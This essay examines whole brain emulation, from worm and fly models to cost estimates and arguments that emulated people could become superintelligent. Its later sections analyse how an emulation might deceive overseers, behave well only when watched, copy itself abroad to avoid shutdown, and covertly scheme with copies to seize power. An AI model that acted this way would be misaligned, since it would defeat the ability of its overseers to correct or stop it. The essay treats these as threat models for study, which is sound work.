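
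### A body, and a way to check the result

Researchers who model animal brains increasingly connect their models to simulated bodies in physics programs, some of which were first developed for training robots. Sensors in the virtual body feed the model's sensory neurons, and the activity of its motor neurons moves the limbs. People disagree about how closely a human copy's new body must match the old one. The engineer learned to draw with a particular hand, and a different hand might spoil the skill. But people adapt to artificial limbs and cochlear implants without becoming somebody else. A copy with good update rules could presumably adapt too, while a frozen copy would need a much more exact reproduction of its old body.

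Checking the result is hard even for small animals. The most developed test, ZAPBench, uses the zebrafish recordings described above. A model receives 10 seconds of activity and predicts the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons, and researchers score it on its average error. The recordings contain one sample per second, far too few to show individual spikes, so a model could score well and still get the spikes wrong. It could also score well by learning statistical patterns without reproducing the mechanism that generates them.

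Other researchers have proposed judging a virtual animal by whether it behaves like a real one in new surroundings. That test has the opposite weakness, since a virtual animal can behave correctly for the wrong internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues want to combine both tests with experiments that switch particular neurons on or off in the animal and in the model and compare the effects. This approach seems right to me, but it mostly wouldn't be possible for the engineer. Nobody would have a recording of her neurons to compare with the copy's, or be able to go back and switch them on and off, so her colleagues and family would have to judge the copy by its behaviour.

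### Results so far, from worms to people

Most of the following figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The size of the mouse model comes from the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best recordings of single neurons | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete | About half the neurons, for minutes | Some basic movements in a simulated body |
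| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, too slow for single spikes | Eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete female brain and male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain model tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons in the cortex | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
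| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | Tiny samples from patients | Human-sized network with estimated wiring |

Critics of brain emulation most often cite the worm. According to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, they argue that a larger brain must be hopeless because the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons replies that researchers have the wiring but lack most of the other data. They have recorded about half the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. A moving worm is hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into loops that no current program can follow.

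I think this answers the claim that emulation has been tried on the worm and failed. But it is less encouraging about future progress, because after forty years researchers still lack the data to emulate an animal with 300 neurons, even though they have had its wiring diagram for most of that time.

The best-known fly model appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, a few assumptions about chemistry, and the same kind of simple firing rule for every neuron. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and tracked how the activity spread, the model identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding.

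News reports have overstated what the model can do. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that it predicted "motor behavior" with 95 per cent accuracy. The sentence it quotes from the paper gives no percentage and is about which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. Predicting which neurons take part in one reflex is much easier than predicting what a fly will do. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent in these tests so that it would not interfere with feeding, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

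Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, built the fly it announced in March 2026 by combining this kind of brain model with NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In the company's video the fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called it the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours. He also claimed that emulating a mouse was now the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

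Futurism quoted no outside experts, but the Carboncopies Foundation and Mineault both denied that anyone had uploaded a fly, even though Carboncopies wants emulation to succeed. The wiring diagram that Eon used covers the fly's brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs, so something other than the copied connections has to turn the brain's commands into steps. The connections are also fixed, so the fly could not learn where the bowl was.

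The claim about scale is wrong, or at least far too simple. Nobody has a mouse wiring diagram. Researchers can hope to record most of the neurons in a fish or a fly, but they cannot do this in a mouse, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent it for the foreseeable future. A mouse emulation would depend on inferring function from structure, which nobody has yet shown to work for a whole brain. Shiu co-wrote their report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

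### Digital twins

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a different approach that news reports easily confuse with emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. The article adds that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be.

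The *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026) uses two kinds of scanner. One measures blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, and the other measures magnetic fields to within about a millisecond. Neither can detect a single neuron firing. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and the scanners measure something like their combined effect.

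To build a model of this kind, researchers show people films or set them tasks, record their brains, and adjust the model until it predicts the recordings. Then they test it on recordings that weren't used to fit it. Many different mechanisms could produce the same blurred signal, so the model can fit the recordings without using the brain's own mechanisms. In the terms of the 2008 roadmap, the result is a simulation, not an emulation. If the engineer spent 140 hours in these scanners, the average per volunteer, the model might predict her response to a photograph of a bridge, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to contain her memories, such as the name of her dog.

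The Stanford team hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will represent brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, perhaps rivalling recordings from implanted electrodes. This hypothesis is interesting and testable, but even if it is right, the model would map the brain's activity without mapping its connections.

Smaller projects have already produced useful models of the same type. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. Inc. Russia reports that an international team has made 6,986 personal brain models from MRI scans to study ageing and dementia. Each has 90 regions, so one region stands in for hundreds of millions of neurons. Researchers tuned each model to a particular person, but it contains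 almost none of what that person knows.

A review led by Ruohan Zhang reaches a similar view of the obstacle. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, the review argues that the quality of a copy depends on how much of the living brain people can measure, not only on computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues also name experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

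### Would emulation come before software AGI?

Schons expects a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, within three to eight years, given around $100 million. If that works, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years, into the second half of the century and possibly close to 2100. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and fish and "a few decades" for a human, but one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so its estimate isn't really independent.

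Two details make the late 2040s look even more optimistic. Schons puts the first human wiring diagram alone at about $100 billion at present prices, more than he allows for the whole emulation, so his date assumes that scanning becomes much cheaper. He also expects the first human emulation to be a generic one that combines data from many people, so a copy of the engineer would take longer still.

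Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave October 2032 as their combined estimate for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reports much later dates. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median for a group of people with strong forecasting records was 2047.

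If the Metaculus date is right, software AGI will come about fifteen years before even an optimistic date for human emulation. The two dates are close only if one combines the slow AGI forecasts with Schons's optimistic dates for emulation. That combination is odd because his optimism depends partly on progress in AI. Programs like PATHFINDER are the reason proofreading no longer looks impossible, and if AI progress stalled, the tools for tracing neurons and predicting their behaviour from structure would probably improve more slowly too. Emulation would also need far more money than anyone now spends on it. I think it is unlikely to come before software AGI unless governments hold back AI development for a long time while work on emulation continues.

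It is unclear how soon emulation would follow AGI. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work dramatically, because the process has dozens of steps that must be done in sequence, and chemistry limits how fast tissue can be handled in many of them. He may be underestimating what an AGI could do. More than 200,000 microscope-years of work is daunting for today's laboratories, but microscopes can run in parallel, and an economy with many capable machines could build far more of them. An AGI could also take over the proofreading and design better experiments on the update rules.

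Some waiting would remain, because fixatives and dyes take time to soak into tissue, and lab-grown neurons need weeks or months to mature before anyone can test how they learn. Careful researchers would also want to emulate a mouse, and watch the emulation learn and remember for a long time, before destroying a human brain to copy it.

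## How an emulated person could become a superintelligence

An emulated engineer would at first be no smarter than the woman whose brain was scanned. She would design bridges with the same skill and at the same pace, and she would be tired by evening. Such an emulation would already be an AGI, but not a superintelligence. According to the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Nick Bostrom treats brain emulation as one of several ways to create a superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*.

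Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They think any digital mind, including an emulated person, could change the world quickly because people can copy it and move it to faster hardware. Copies of one mind should also find it easy to cooperate, and a capable enough mind could improve itself or design a better one. People could also save a mind at its most productive and return to that version whenever they liked.

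### Running faster

A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, which limits how fast a biological brain can think. But if the company running the emulated engineer moves her to hardware that computes each step in half the time, she thinks twice as fast, and the outside world seems to her to slow down. At 1,000 times normal speed, she would experience almost three years in a day.

Salamon gives the example of an arms race. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If the leader in a future arms race had a similar head start, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, those four years would give it 4,000 years of thinking time. Salamon hopes the leader would use that time to design careful safety measures, though it could also use it to design weapons.

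The multiplication is correct, but it applies only to thinking. The harvests, voyages and experiments that were also part of four thousand years of human history would still happen at ordinary speed.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, examines this problem in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people go in, live there for a year, and come out after one day has passed outside, so the speed-up factor is 365. They can't send or receive anything in the meantime. Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher whose hard drive fails on the second day has to wait the rest of the year for a new one. Without outside critics, a team can spend months on an approach that any visitor would have called crazy. The people inside also age, so somebody who used the chamber to earn a dozen doctorates would spend the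 best years of his life there.

The chamber would help people whose work is urgent and self-contained, such as programmers with a year's backlog of bugs or analysts at a hedge fund. Branwen doubts it would change the world much.

An emulation would escape most of these drawbacks. She could use the internet, although at 365 times human speed a page that loads in one second would seem to her to take about six minutes. While waiting she could work on something else, or her employer could slow her down to save electricity. Power stations and chip factories outside would supply her electricity and hardware, and she would not age. People could also copy and alter her, which they can't do to somebody in the chamber. Branwen therefore thinks sceptics who dismiss fast minds as "brains in a box" are wrongly picturing the chamber instead of a computer with a network connection.

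He is right about the isolation, but a sped-up emulation would still have to wait for physical processes. For example, engineers commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, which an engineer running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as about 77 years.

### How much the waiting matters

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much the waiting costs. If p is the share of a job's original time that speeds up, and s is the speed-up factor, then

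overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a bridge project takes 100 weeks, 90 for thinking, drawing and checking, and 10 for testing materials. At s = 1,000, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the tests still take 10 weeks. The project then takes a little over 10 weeks, so the gain is about 9.9. An infinitely fast engineer would raise the gain only to 10.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Gain at 5× | Gain at 100× | Gain at 1,000× |
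|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |

The four-year lead in Salamon's example, at a thousandfold speed-up, would be worth 4,000 years of ordinary progress only if all the work sped up. It is worth about 40 years if 90 per cent of the work speeds up, and about 364 years if 99 per cent does. Either lead could still decide an arms race.

The share depends on the job. It might be close to 100 per cent for pure mathematics, and very low for a drug trial that must follow patients for five years. It also depends on computers, as Salamon points out. Emulations would speed up as hardware improved, so their own computers would never seem to get faster. At 1,000 times human speed, an engineer would experience a one-hour structural simulation as a wait of nearly six weeks.

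The share isn't entirely fixed, because someone with a lot of time to think can reorganise the job. She could study every published test before ordering a new one, or order fifty tests at once instead of one after another, as her old firm would have done. This would cut the waiting time, though concrete would still take just as long to harden.

Branwen also uses Amdahl's law to argue that employers would want fast minds. As specialised programs speed up, the human who chooses which one to run accounts for a growing share of the total time. An emulation could replace that human even if it was slightly worse at each task than the best specialised program. This argument seems sound where speed is valuable, but it applies equally to software AGI, which might do the same job more cheaply.

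### Copying and restoring

Training another bridge engineer takes years, while copying an emulated one takes minutes or hours. If an emulation spends two years learning Persian, every copy her employer makes of her afterwards will know it. But copies made earlier will still have to learn it themselves, because nobody knows how to merge what two diverging minds have learned.

Each running copy needs its own hardware. Salamon and Shulman point out that computers might accumulate for years before anyone makes a digital mind. The first successful one could then spread across all of them almost at once. They mention billions of copies, which is plausible only if each copy needs about as much hardware as one person can afford.

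Saving a mind's state makes each copy more productive. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and picking out the moment at which she works best, perhaps the morning after a good night's sleep. Her employer starts a copy from that moment for each short task and deletes it when the task is done. Every copy starts out rested, and the employer doesn't pay to run her while she sleeps. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

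His figure is a guess, but the direction is surely right. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so round-the-clock work alone would give a factor of more than four. But the copy knows nothing that happened after Tuesday at ten. For a longer job, Shulman would let one copy read the documents, save her again, and start later copies from that version. A project that changes every day would constantly need new saved states, and some copy would have to stay awake long enough to follow the changes.

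The method also involves deleting enormous numbers of copies, many of whom might object. Shulman thinks some would not object, because they would care more about the shared project than about their own survival, or would see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. How much work they would do is a separate question from whether an employer could find such people and whether it would be wrong to use them this way.

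### Working together

Ten thousand copies of one engineer would need fewer managers, contracts and lawyers than ten thousand strangers. They would share her training, her vocabulary and most of her aims, so they could hand over half-finished work with little explanation. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Such a group might develop a better way of training emulations and profit from it for years, because members would not take the secret elsewhere or flood the market with unauthorised copies. The same loyalty would help a group that wanted to take power.

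Similarity also has a drawback, which Shulman discusses less. If the engineer tends to overlook a certain kind of fatigue crack, all ten thousand copies will tend to overlook it, and having a second copy check the drawing won't help much. Branwen warns that a closed team in the chamber can follow a bad idea for a long time, and the risk is even greater when every member has the same personality. An employer would do better with copies of a few hundred different people, but would lose some of the easy cooperation.

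Amdahl's law also applies to copying, with the number of copies in place of s. If 1 per cent of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, ten thousand copies can finish it at most about 99 times as fast as one. Running the copies faster shortens those steps if they consist of thinking, so combining speed with copying helps more than either does alone.

### Improving the mind or building its successor

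Copying the engineer and speeding her up does not make her any cleverer. A thousand fast copies of her would still fail to understand anything permanently beyond her. Superintelligence across nearly all fields would probably require improving her mind or using it to build a better one.

Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part has unpredictable effects elsewhere. The brain wasn't designed to be easy to upgrade. But evolution improved brains by trial and error, and experimenters could do the same with emulations much faster.

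Shulman says experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies different lessons, test them all, and start the next round from the best performer. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most such alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, he says, but a few might help, and the experimenters could copy those at once. These gains could build on one another, whereas starting copies from a well-rested state raises output only once.

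Nobody knows how much altering an emulated mind could improve its abilities. People already vary widely in ability, so it seems reasonable to expect some alterations to help. Better memory and longer concentration are plausible early gains. It is a much bigger assumption that the improvements would continue well beyond the abilities of the cleverest human who has ever lived. Altering a mind could also change what it values.

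The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for continuing improvement in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. For emulations, the argument has a gap at the first step, because scientists could copy a brain without understanding how it works. The emulated engineer would then inherit at most the ability to copy brains, and a copy is no cleverer than the original. Good's argument applies only once emulations learn enough about how thinking works to design something better than a human mind.

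An emulated person might help create a superintelligence without becoming one, by building a different kind of mind. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design software AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so a world with emulations would not stay the same for long. Either the emulations would produce software AGI or something would permanently stop the research.

The argument only works if emulation comes before software AGI, which now looks unlikely. The waiting problem also applies, because AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models, which takes a long time even on very large computers. For an emulated researcher running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month training run would last 250 subjective years. Fast researchers could prepare better experiments and choose among them more wisely, but they would still need more processors to run the experiments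 sooner, and the emulations would compete with the experiments for those processors.

### What present hardware would allow

The number of processors an emulation needs depends mainly on how much memory it needs, and 20,000 is a reasonable middle estimate. A processor comparable to Nvidia's H100, which AI companies use widely, rents for about $2 an hour. Running one emulation would therefore cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year.

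She would fit on 20,000 processors only if modellers could remove many of her weakest connections without harming her, which nobody has shown to be possible. An emulation that can learn needs to store more information about each connection than one that can't, perhaps twice as much. Without removing connections, she would need about 40,000 processors and cost $80,000 an hour.

Her speed would be modest too. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at five times human speed it has 20 microseconds for each step. With 20,000 processors, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. That leaves 9 microseconds for the connections and for sending signals between processors. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone require. A richer owner could spread her over more processors,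 but at 100 times human speed each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

Five times human speed is therefore an optimistic ceiling for this design. No simulation of a human-sized network has come close. At its fastest, the Fudan model ran 65 times slower than a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower.

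The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is that the world will have AI processors equivalent to about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. These could run 5,000 emulations, and one per cent of them could run 50.

| | 50 emulations | 5,000 emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI processors in 2027 | 1% | 100% |
| Person-years per calendar year at human speed | 50 | 5,000 |
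| Person-years per calendar year at 5× | 250 | 25,000 |
| Running cost per year | $17.5 billion | $1.75 trillion |

These are years of subjective time, including nights. If emulations could work around the clock by being restored from rested copies, 250 person-years would equal nearly 1,100 ordinary working years, and 25,000 would equal about 110,000. These totals are comparable to the annual output of a large engineering firm and a very large company, respectively. The larger total would require every AI processor on Earth.

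An hour of the engineer's thought would cost $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at normal speed, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. The 20,000 processors that run her could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large language model, if each copy needed 8 to 16 processors. A billion emulations, the sort of number Salamon mentions, would need 200,000 times the whole 2027 stock of processors. One of Shulman's smaller experiments, in which a thousand copies test teaching methods for a subjective year, would cost about $70 billion even at five times human speed. Storing her two petabytes in an ordinary cloud service would cost around $40,000 a month, the same as running her for an hour of real time.

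### Why the large and small figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the hardware. Small brain models already run much faster than the tissue they represent. Since 2014, researchers have competed to speed up a standard test simulation of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortical surface, which has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. *Constructive community race* (2025) reports that they have cut the running time by a factor of about a hundred, and that the simulation now runs around ten times faster than real tissue. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a machine with purpose-built hardware for routing signals that ran it twenty times faster than real tissue.

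Other engineers build electronic circuits that physically behave like neurons, so no processor has to solve the equations. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes one such chip, BrainScaleS-2, whose neurons run 1,000 times faster than living ones. Its predecessor's neurons typically ran 10,000 times faster than living ones, according to *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024). A thousandfold speed-up is therefore physically possible for simple neurons.

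But these machines are tiny compared with a brain. The standard test circuit has less than a millionth of a human brain's neurons. One silicon wafer of the older BrainScaleS system, 20 centimetres across, holds about 200,000 neurons and 43 million connections, so a human brain would need more than two million wafers. The system uses an old manufacturing process, and a modern one could fit far more onto each wafer. Heat would still be a problem, and Branwen regards it as the main limit on how fast emulations could run.

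The limit on sending messages may also be less strict than the fivefold estimate implies. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so if engineers kept closely connected neurons on the same chip or on neighbouring ones, the processors holding distant parts could exchange messages much less often than once per step.

A simpler model would make a bigger difference. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith judged that about 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at the tasks it performs. That is a ten-thousandth of what a detailed emulation would need. About eight H100s could supply it for $16 an hour, and the 2027 stock could run more than 12 million such minds.

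But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match a brain's performance, which is easier than copying a particular person. He also notes that memory imposes its own limits. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The brain has at least 10^14 connections, so that is at most about one bit for every twenty connections. The engineer would fit in that memory only if nearly all the detail in her wiring were redundant.

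Modellers might reduce the computing needed to run her by training a smaller neural network to imitate her emulation. The network could probably learn to predict her next few seconds of speech much more easily than how her opinions would change over ten years. To produce training data for those long-term changes, modellers might have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time. Even if the smaller network imitated her successfully, it would count as an emulation only if it still worked the way her brain did.

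The third difference is the date. The estimate of 5,000 emulations assumes 2027 hardware, but nobody expects a human emulation by then unless software AGI arrives first and speeds up the work enormously. Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. Zanichelli and colleagues found that a leading supercomputer of 2024 has about 540 times as much memory as one of 2004. If the cost of the memory an emulation needs fell by the same factor over the next twenty years, the emulated engineer would cost about $74 an hour, less than a living professional. This is only a rough guide, because the comparison ignores what the two supercomputers cost, but it shows that we can conclude little about the 2040s from the 2027 figures.

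Early emulations would therefore probably be too slow, expensive and few to count as a superintelligence. They could still be useful to a government or a rich company with a problem that only certain people could solve. The organisation could save an emulation of its best engineer, copy it, and start the copies fresh from the saved version every morning, even if they ran little faster than a person. Fifty emulations running five times faster than people would each have 20 subjective years to work during a four-year lead. If 90 per cent of their work ran five times faster and the rest did not speed up, that lead would be worth about 14 years of ordinary progress.

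## Why an emulated person may be easier to imagine than abstract software

Someone who hears that fifty emulated engineers might decide an arms race may object to the price of the processors, but is unlikely to object that engineers can't make plans. If the story were about a computer program instead, the same listener might well say that programs don't plan anything and don't care who wins. The emulation comparison makes use of this difference. As an argument, it runs:

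1. Many people doubt that AI could be dangerous because they doubt that software could understand, want, plan or deceive.
2. They accept that people do all of these things.
3. A faithful emulation of a person would do them too, and it would be software.
4. So anyone who accepts that such an emulation is possible has only its speed, its numbers and its power left to dispute.

The conclusion is only that some software could be dangerous in the way a person can. It doesn't follow that anyone will build such software, or that AI made by training would resemble it.

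The argument's weakest premise is that people dismiss AI risk because they doubt software could plan as well as a person. An economist might expect AI to plan brilliantly and still trust competition, courts and police to keep it in check. Imagining an emulated engineer gives that economist no new reason to worry. Anyone who thinks a brain does something no computer can reproduce can also reject the premise that an emulation would be a faithful copy.

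### Who makes the argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, comes closest to arguing that an emulated person may be easier to imagine than abstract software. On his blog, Cold Takes, he uses the name "digital people" for detailed computer simulations of particular people. In *Digital People FAQ*, he writes that thinking about them "helps form intuitions about just how productive and powerful advanced AI could be". In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he calls them "a particularly easy way to imagine the consequences" of duplicating human minds and controlling what they experience. He reasons that readers already know what human minds are like and expect to be able to copy and reprogram software.

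Both remarks concern power. Karnofsky doesn't say in them that digital people help anyone see why AI might turn against humanity, and he thinks a world full of digital people could be very good or very bad. When he argues elsewhere that AI could defeat all of humanity, he instead asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. This example involves human abilities but doesn't assume brain scanning.

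Other writers use emulations to argue that superintelligence is possible. Foresight Institute's *More thoughts on the Singularity Summit* treats human societies as proof that something more intelligent than a single human can exist, and suggests putting a thousand emulated brains in a box and running them as fast as the hardware allows. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* explains that speed and copying could turn one uploaded brain into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". The article warns about uploads themselves and does not suggest that they help explain other kinds of AI.

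Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an emulation as "a robot brain, but recognizably human". In Klein's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains that the book analyses what the world would be like if emulations were the first cheap human-level AI. In a talk about the book, he suggests that ordinary humans could live peacefully as pensioners, because emulations would rely on the same legal and financial institutions and would not want to undermine them.

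James Miller's *Singularity Rising* also has a chapter on emulations. According to Hanson's Overcoming Bias review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Miller concentrates on what emulations would mean for humans and notes that many emulations could die of poverty or obsolescence. Salamon and Shulman, by contrast, count familiarity as a safety advantage, because emulations are a "relatively known quantity" that people could prepare for before they arrived.

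The full argument, which includes wanting and deceiving, therefore seems to have no standard published version. It is a natural extension of what Karnofsky wrote, but he isn't responsible for its weaknesses.

### Five common doubts

Imagining an emulated person answers the objection that software only follows its program, at least for anyone who accepts that brains work by physical processes. An emulated engineer would follow her program at every step, but the program would describe how neurons affect one another and would contain no instructions about bridges or lying. If she hid a mistake in a drawing, her employer could search the code and find no line that told her to do it. She would have hidden it for the same reasons as the living engineer, perhaps because she was embarrassed and wanted to keep the contract.

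Many people don't accept that a brain is a machine. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay in favour of preserving brains so that people can upload them later, imagines grandchildren concluding that their grandparents died because they couldn't accept being "physical machines". If people resist the idea that strongly, comparing AI to an emulated person won't work for them.

A faithful copy of the engineer would pursue the goals she had, which were to build a longer bridge than her rival's, to see her sister at Christmas and to stay alive. People may doubt that software would have goals because a calculator has none, and it is natural to suppose that a much bigger calculator would have none either. This doubt disappears too, at least for emulations.

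But giving the machine human goals can also suggest that only human goals are dangerous. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, responded this way to *The Age of Em*. In Econlib (2016), he predicts that humans will stay in charge as long as AIs are "psychologically robot-like", but that human-like emulations would "probably do terrible things to the first generation of biological humans to meet them". He doubts that they would be conscious but is no less afraid of them.

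Caplan's reaction is weak evidence about readers in general, but he is the sort of doubter the comparison should persuade, and it only partly persuaded him. He finds emulations frightening but remains relaxed about other AI. He even expects employers to choose robot-like people to emulate, which would make the emulations safer too.

Comparing AI to an emulated person weakens the doubt that software could affect the world from inside a computer, although ordinary remote work weakens it just as much. Karnofsky imagines a digital person at a virtual desk, answering emails and making video calls with a simulated face. Millions of people already have colleagues they have never met in person, and such a colleague can hire a contractor, move money, spread a rumour or talk somebody into resigning.

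Karnofsky grants that digital people might be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that need a strong body or a meeting in person, depending on what robots are available. But he thinks they could do whatever was necessary to increase the supply of computers, and hence their own numbers. That is a large claim, because making and running more computers takes mines, factories and power stations. Until robots can do the physical work, an emulated engineer needs humans for jobs such as pouring concrete, and those humans can refuse or call the police.

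Whoever controls the power supply can switch off an emulation as easily as any other program, but thinking of software as a person changes what one expects to happen beforehand. Unlike a calculator, an emulated engineer would know about the off switch. The engineer might behave impeccably while anyone was watching, ask a journalist for help, or arrange for a copy to run in another country. Karnofsky expects digital people to care a lot about making sure that nobody shuts down their server.

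Her employer might also hesitate, because switching off something that begged for its life in a dead colleague's voice would be much harder than closing a program.

An escaped emulation would have trouble hiding, however. If she needs the 10,000 to 40,000 processors that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates, she can't run on a laptop, and a data centre big enough for her could be traced through its owner or its electricity use. An off switch is a good safeguard for a few emulations on known machines. It is less reliable if there are thousands of emulations, if several countries run them, or if the people who control the switch depend on their work.

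Imagining an emulated person hardly helps to answer the objection that intelligence brings no power, and it may make the objection more convincing. Most people know someone brilliant who has never run anything, and the engineer may be such a person. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of this objection about animals. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. Another objection on the list is that humans may dominate other species because they communicate and store knowledge, not because each human is so clever.

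That second objection may not apply to emulations, because ten thousand copies could also communicate and store knowledge. But then the argument depends on their numbers and cooperation, which the reader has to judge separately. Knowing that the system is a person helps the reader see that it could want power, but not how likely it is to get any.

### An ambitious engineer with a hundred copies

Suppose the engineer was ambitious as well as capable. She had always wanted to run her firm and thought its leaders were fools. The firm now has a hundred copies of her, running at ten times human speed and connected to the internet, who spend their days checking drawings for no pay.

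The staff go home at six in the evening and come back at eight in the morning. Those 14 hours last 140 hours for each copy. If the firm starts the copies from a rested state, as Shulman proposes, they can work the whole time. A hundred copies then have 14,000 working hours between them each night, which is about seven years of full-time work for one person, and over a weekend they have 31 years of it.

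She could use some of this time on her own plans. She could read every contract the firm has signed and look for clauses that would embarrass the directors. She and her ninety-nine copies could each spend a week studying a different client's business, then write that client a personal letter. Before an awkward conversation she could rehearse with another copy, and during it she would have twenty seconds to think in every two-second pause. She could take freelance jobs under other names and use the money to hire people who didn't know she was an emulation. The living engineer already had the abilities all this requires, but she didn't have the time, or ninety-nine colleagues who thought as she did and were unlikely to report her.

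The outside world would slow her down. A three-day wait for a bank to open an account would feel like a month to her, and waiting until the next morning for a director's reply would feel like nearly a week. She would probably respond by running many schemes at once, which would give other people more chances to notice one of them.

Money is a bigger obstacle. To become independent of the firm, she would have to pay for her own hardware. At $40,000 an hour each, a hundred copies of her would cost $4 million an hour. Running at ten times human speed, they would do 1,000 hours of work in that hour. At $200 for each hour of professional work, they would earn $200,000, a twentieth of their cost. Present hardware also couldn't run her that fast.

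So an early emulation would depend on an owner who was willing to lose money on her. If the cost fell by a factor of 540, which might take twenty years, and the hardware also became fast enough, a hundred copies would cost about $7,400 an hour and could earn 27 times that. She could then live without her employer, even though her character hadn't changed, and pay for more copies out of her profits for as long as she had customers.

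A hundred talented conspirators with seven working years a night could do a great deal of damage beyond ruining a firm, especially if they found allies in a government. But human groups of that size have often tried to seize power, and rivals, informers and police have usually stopped them. To take control from humanity permanently, she would need many more copies, very powerful weapons or an institution already prepared to hand it over. The comparison with human conspirators can't settle whether she could get any of these, but it raises that question, which is more useful than arguing about whether software can want anything.

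Caplan adds an argument about longer periods. A faster emulation lives through more of its own generations while humans live through one, so a small risk of war in each emulated generation can become a large one for humans. If the risk per emulated generation is p and there are n such generations, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a tenfold speed-up gives about a 10 per cent chance of war per human generation, and a thousandfold speed-up makes war almost certain. Caplan also expects p to rise, because emulations would come to see themselves as a separate people and would outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth but no longer work.

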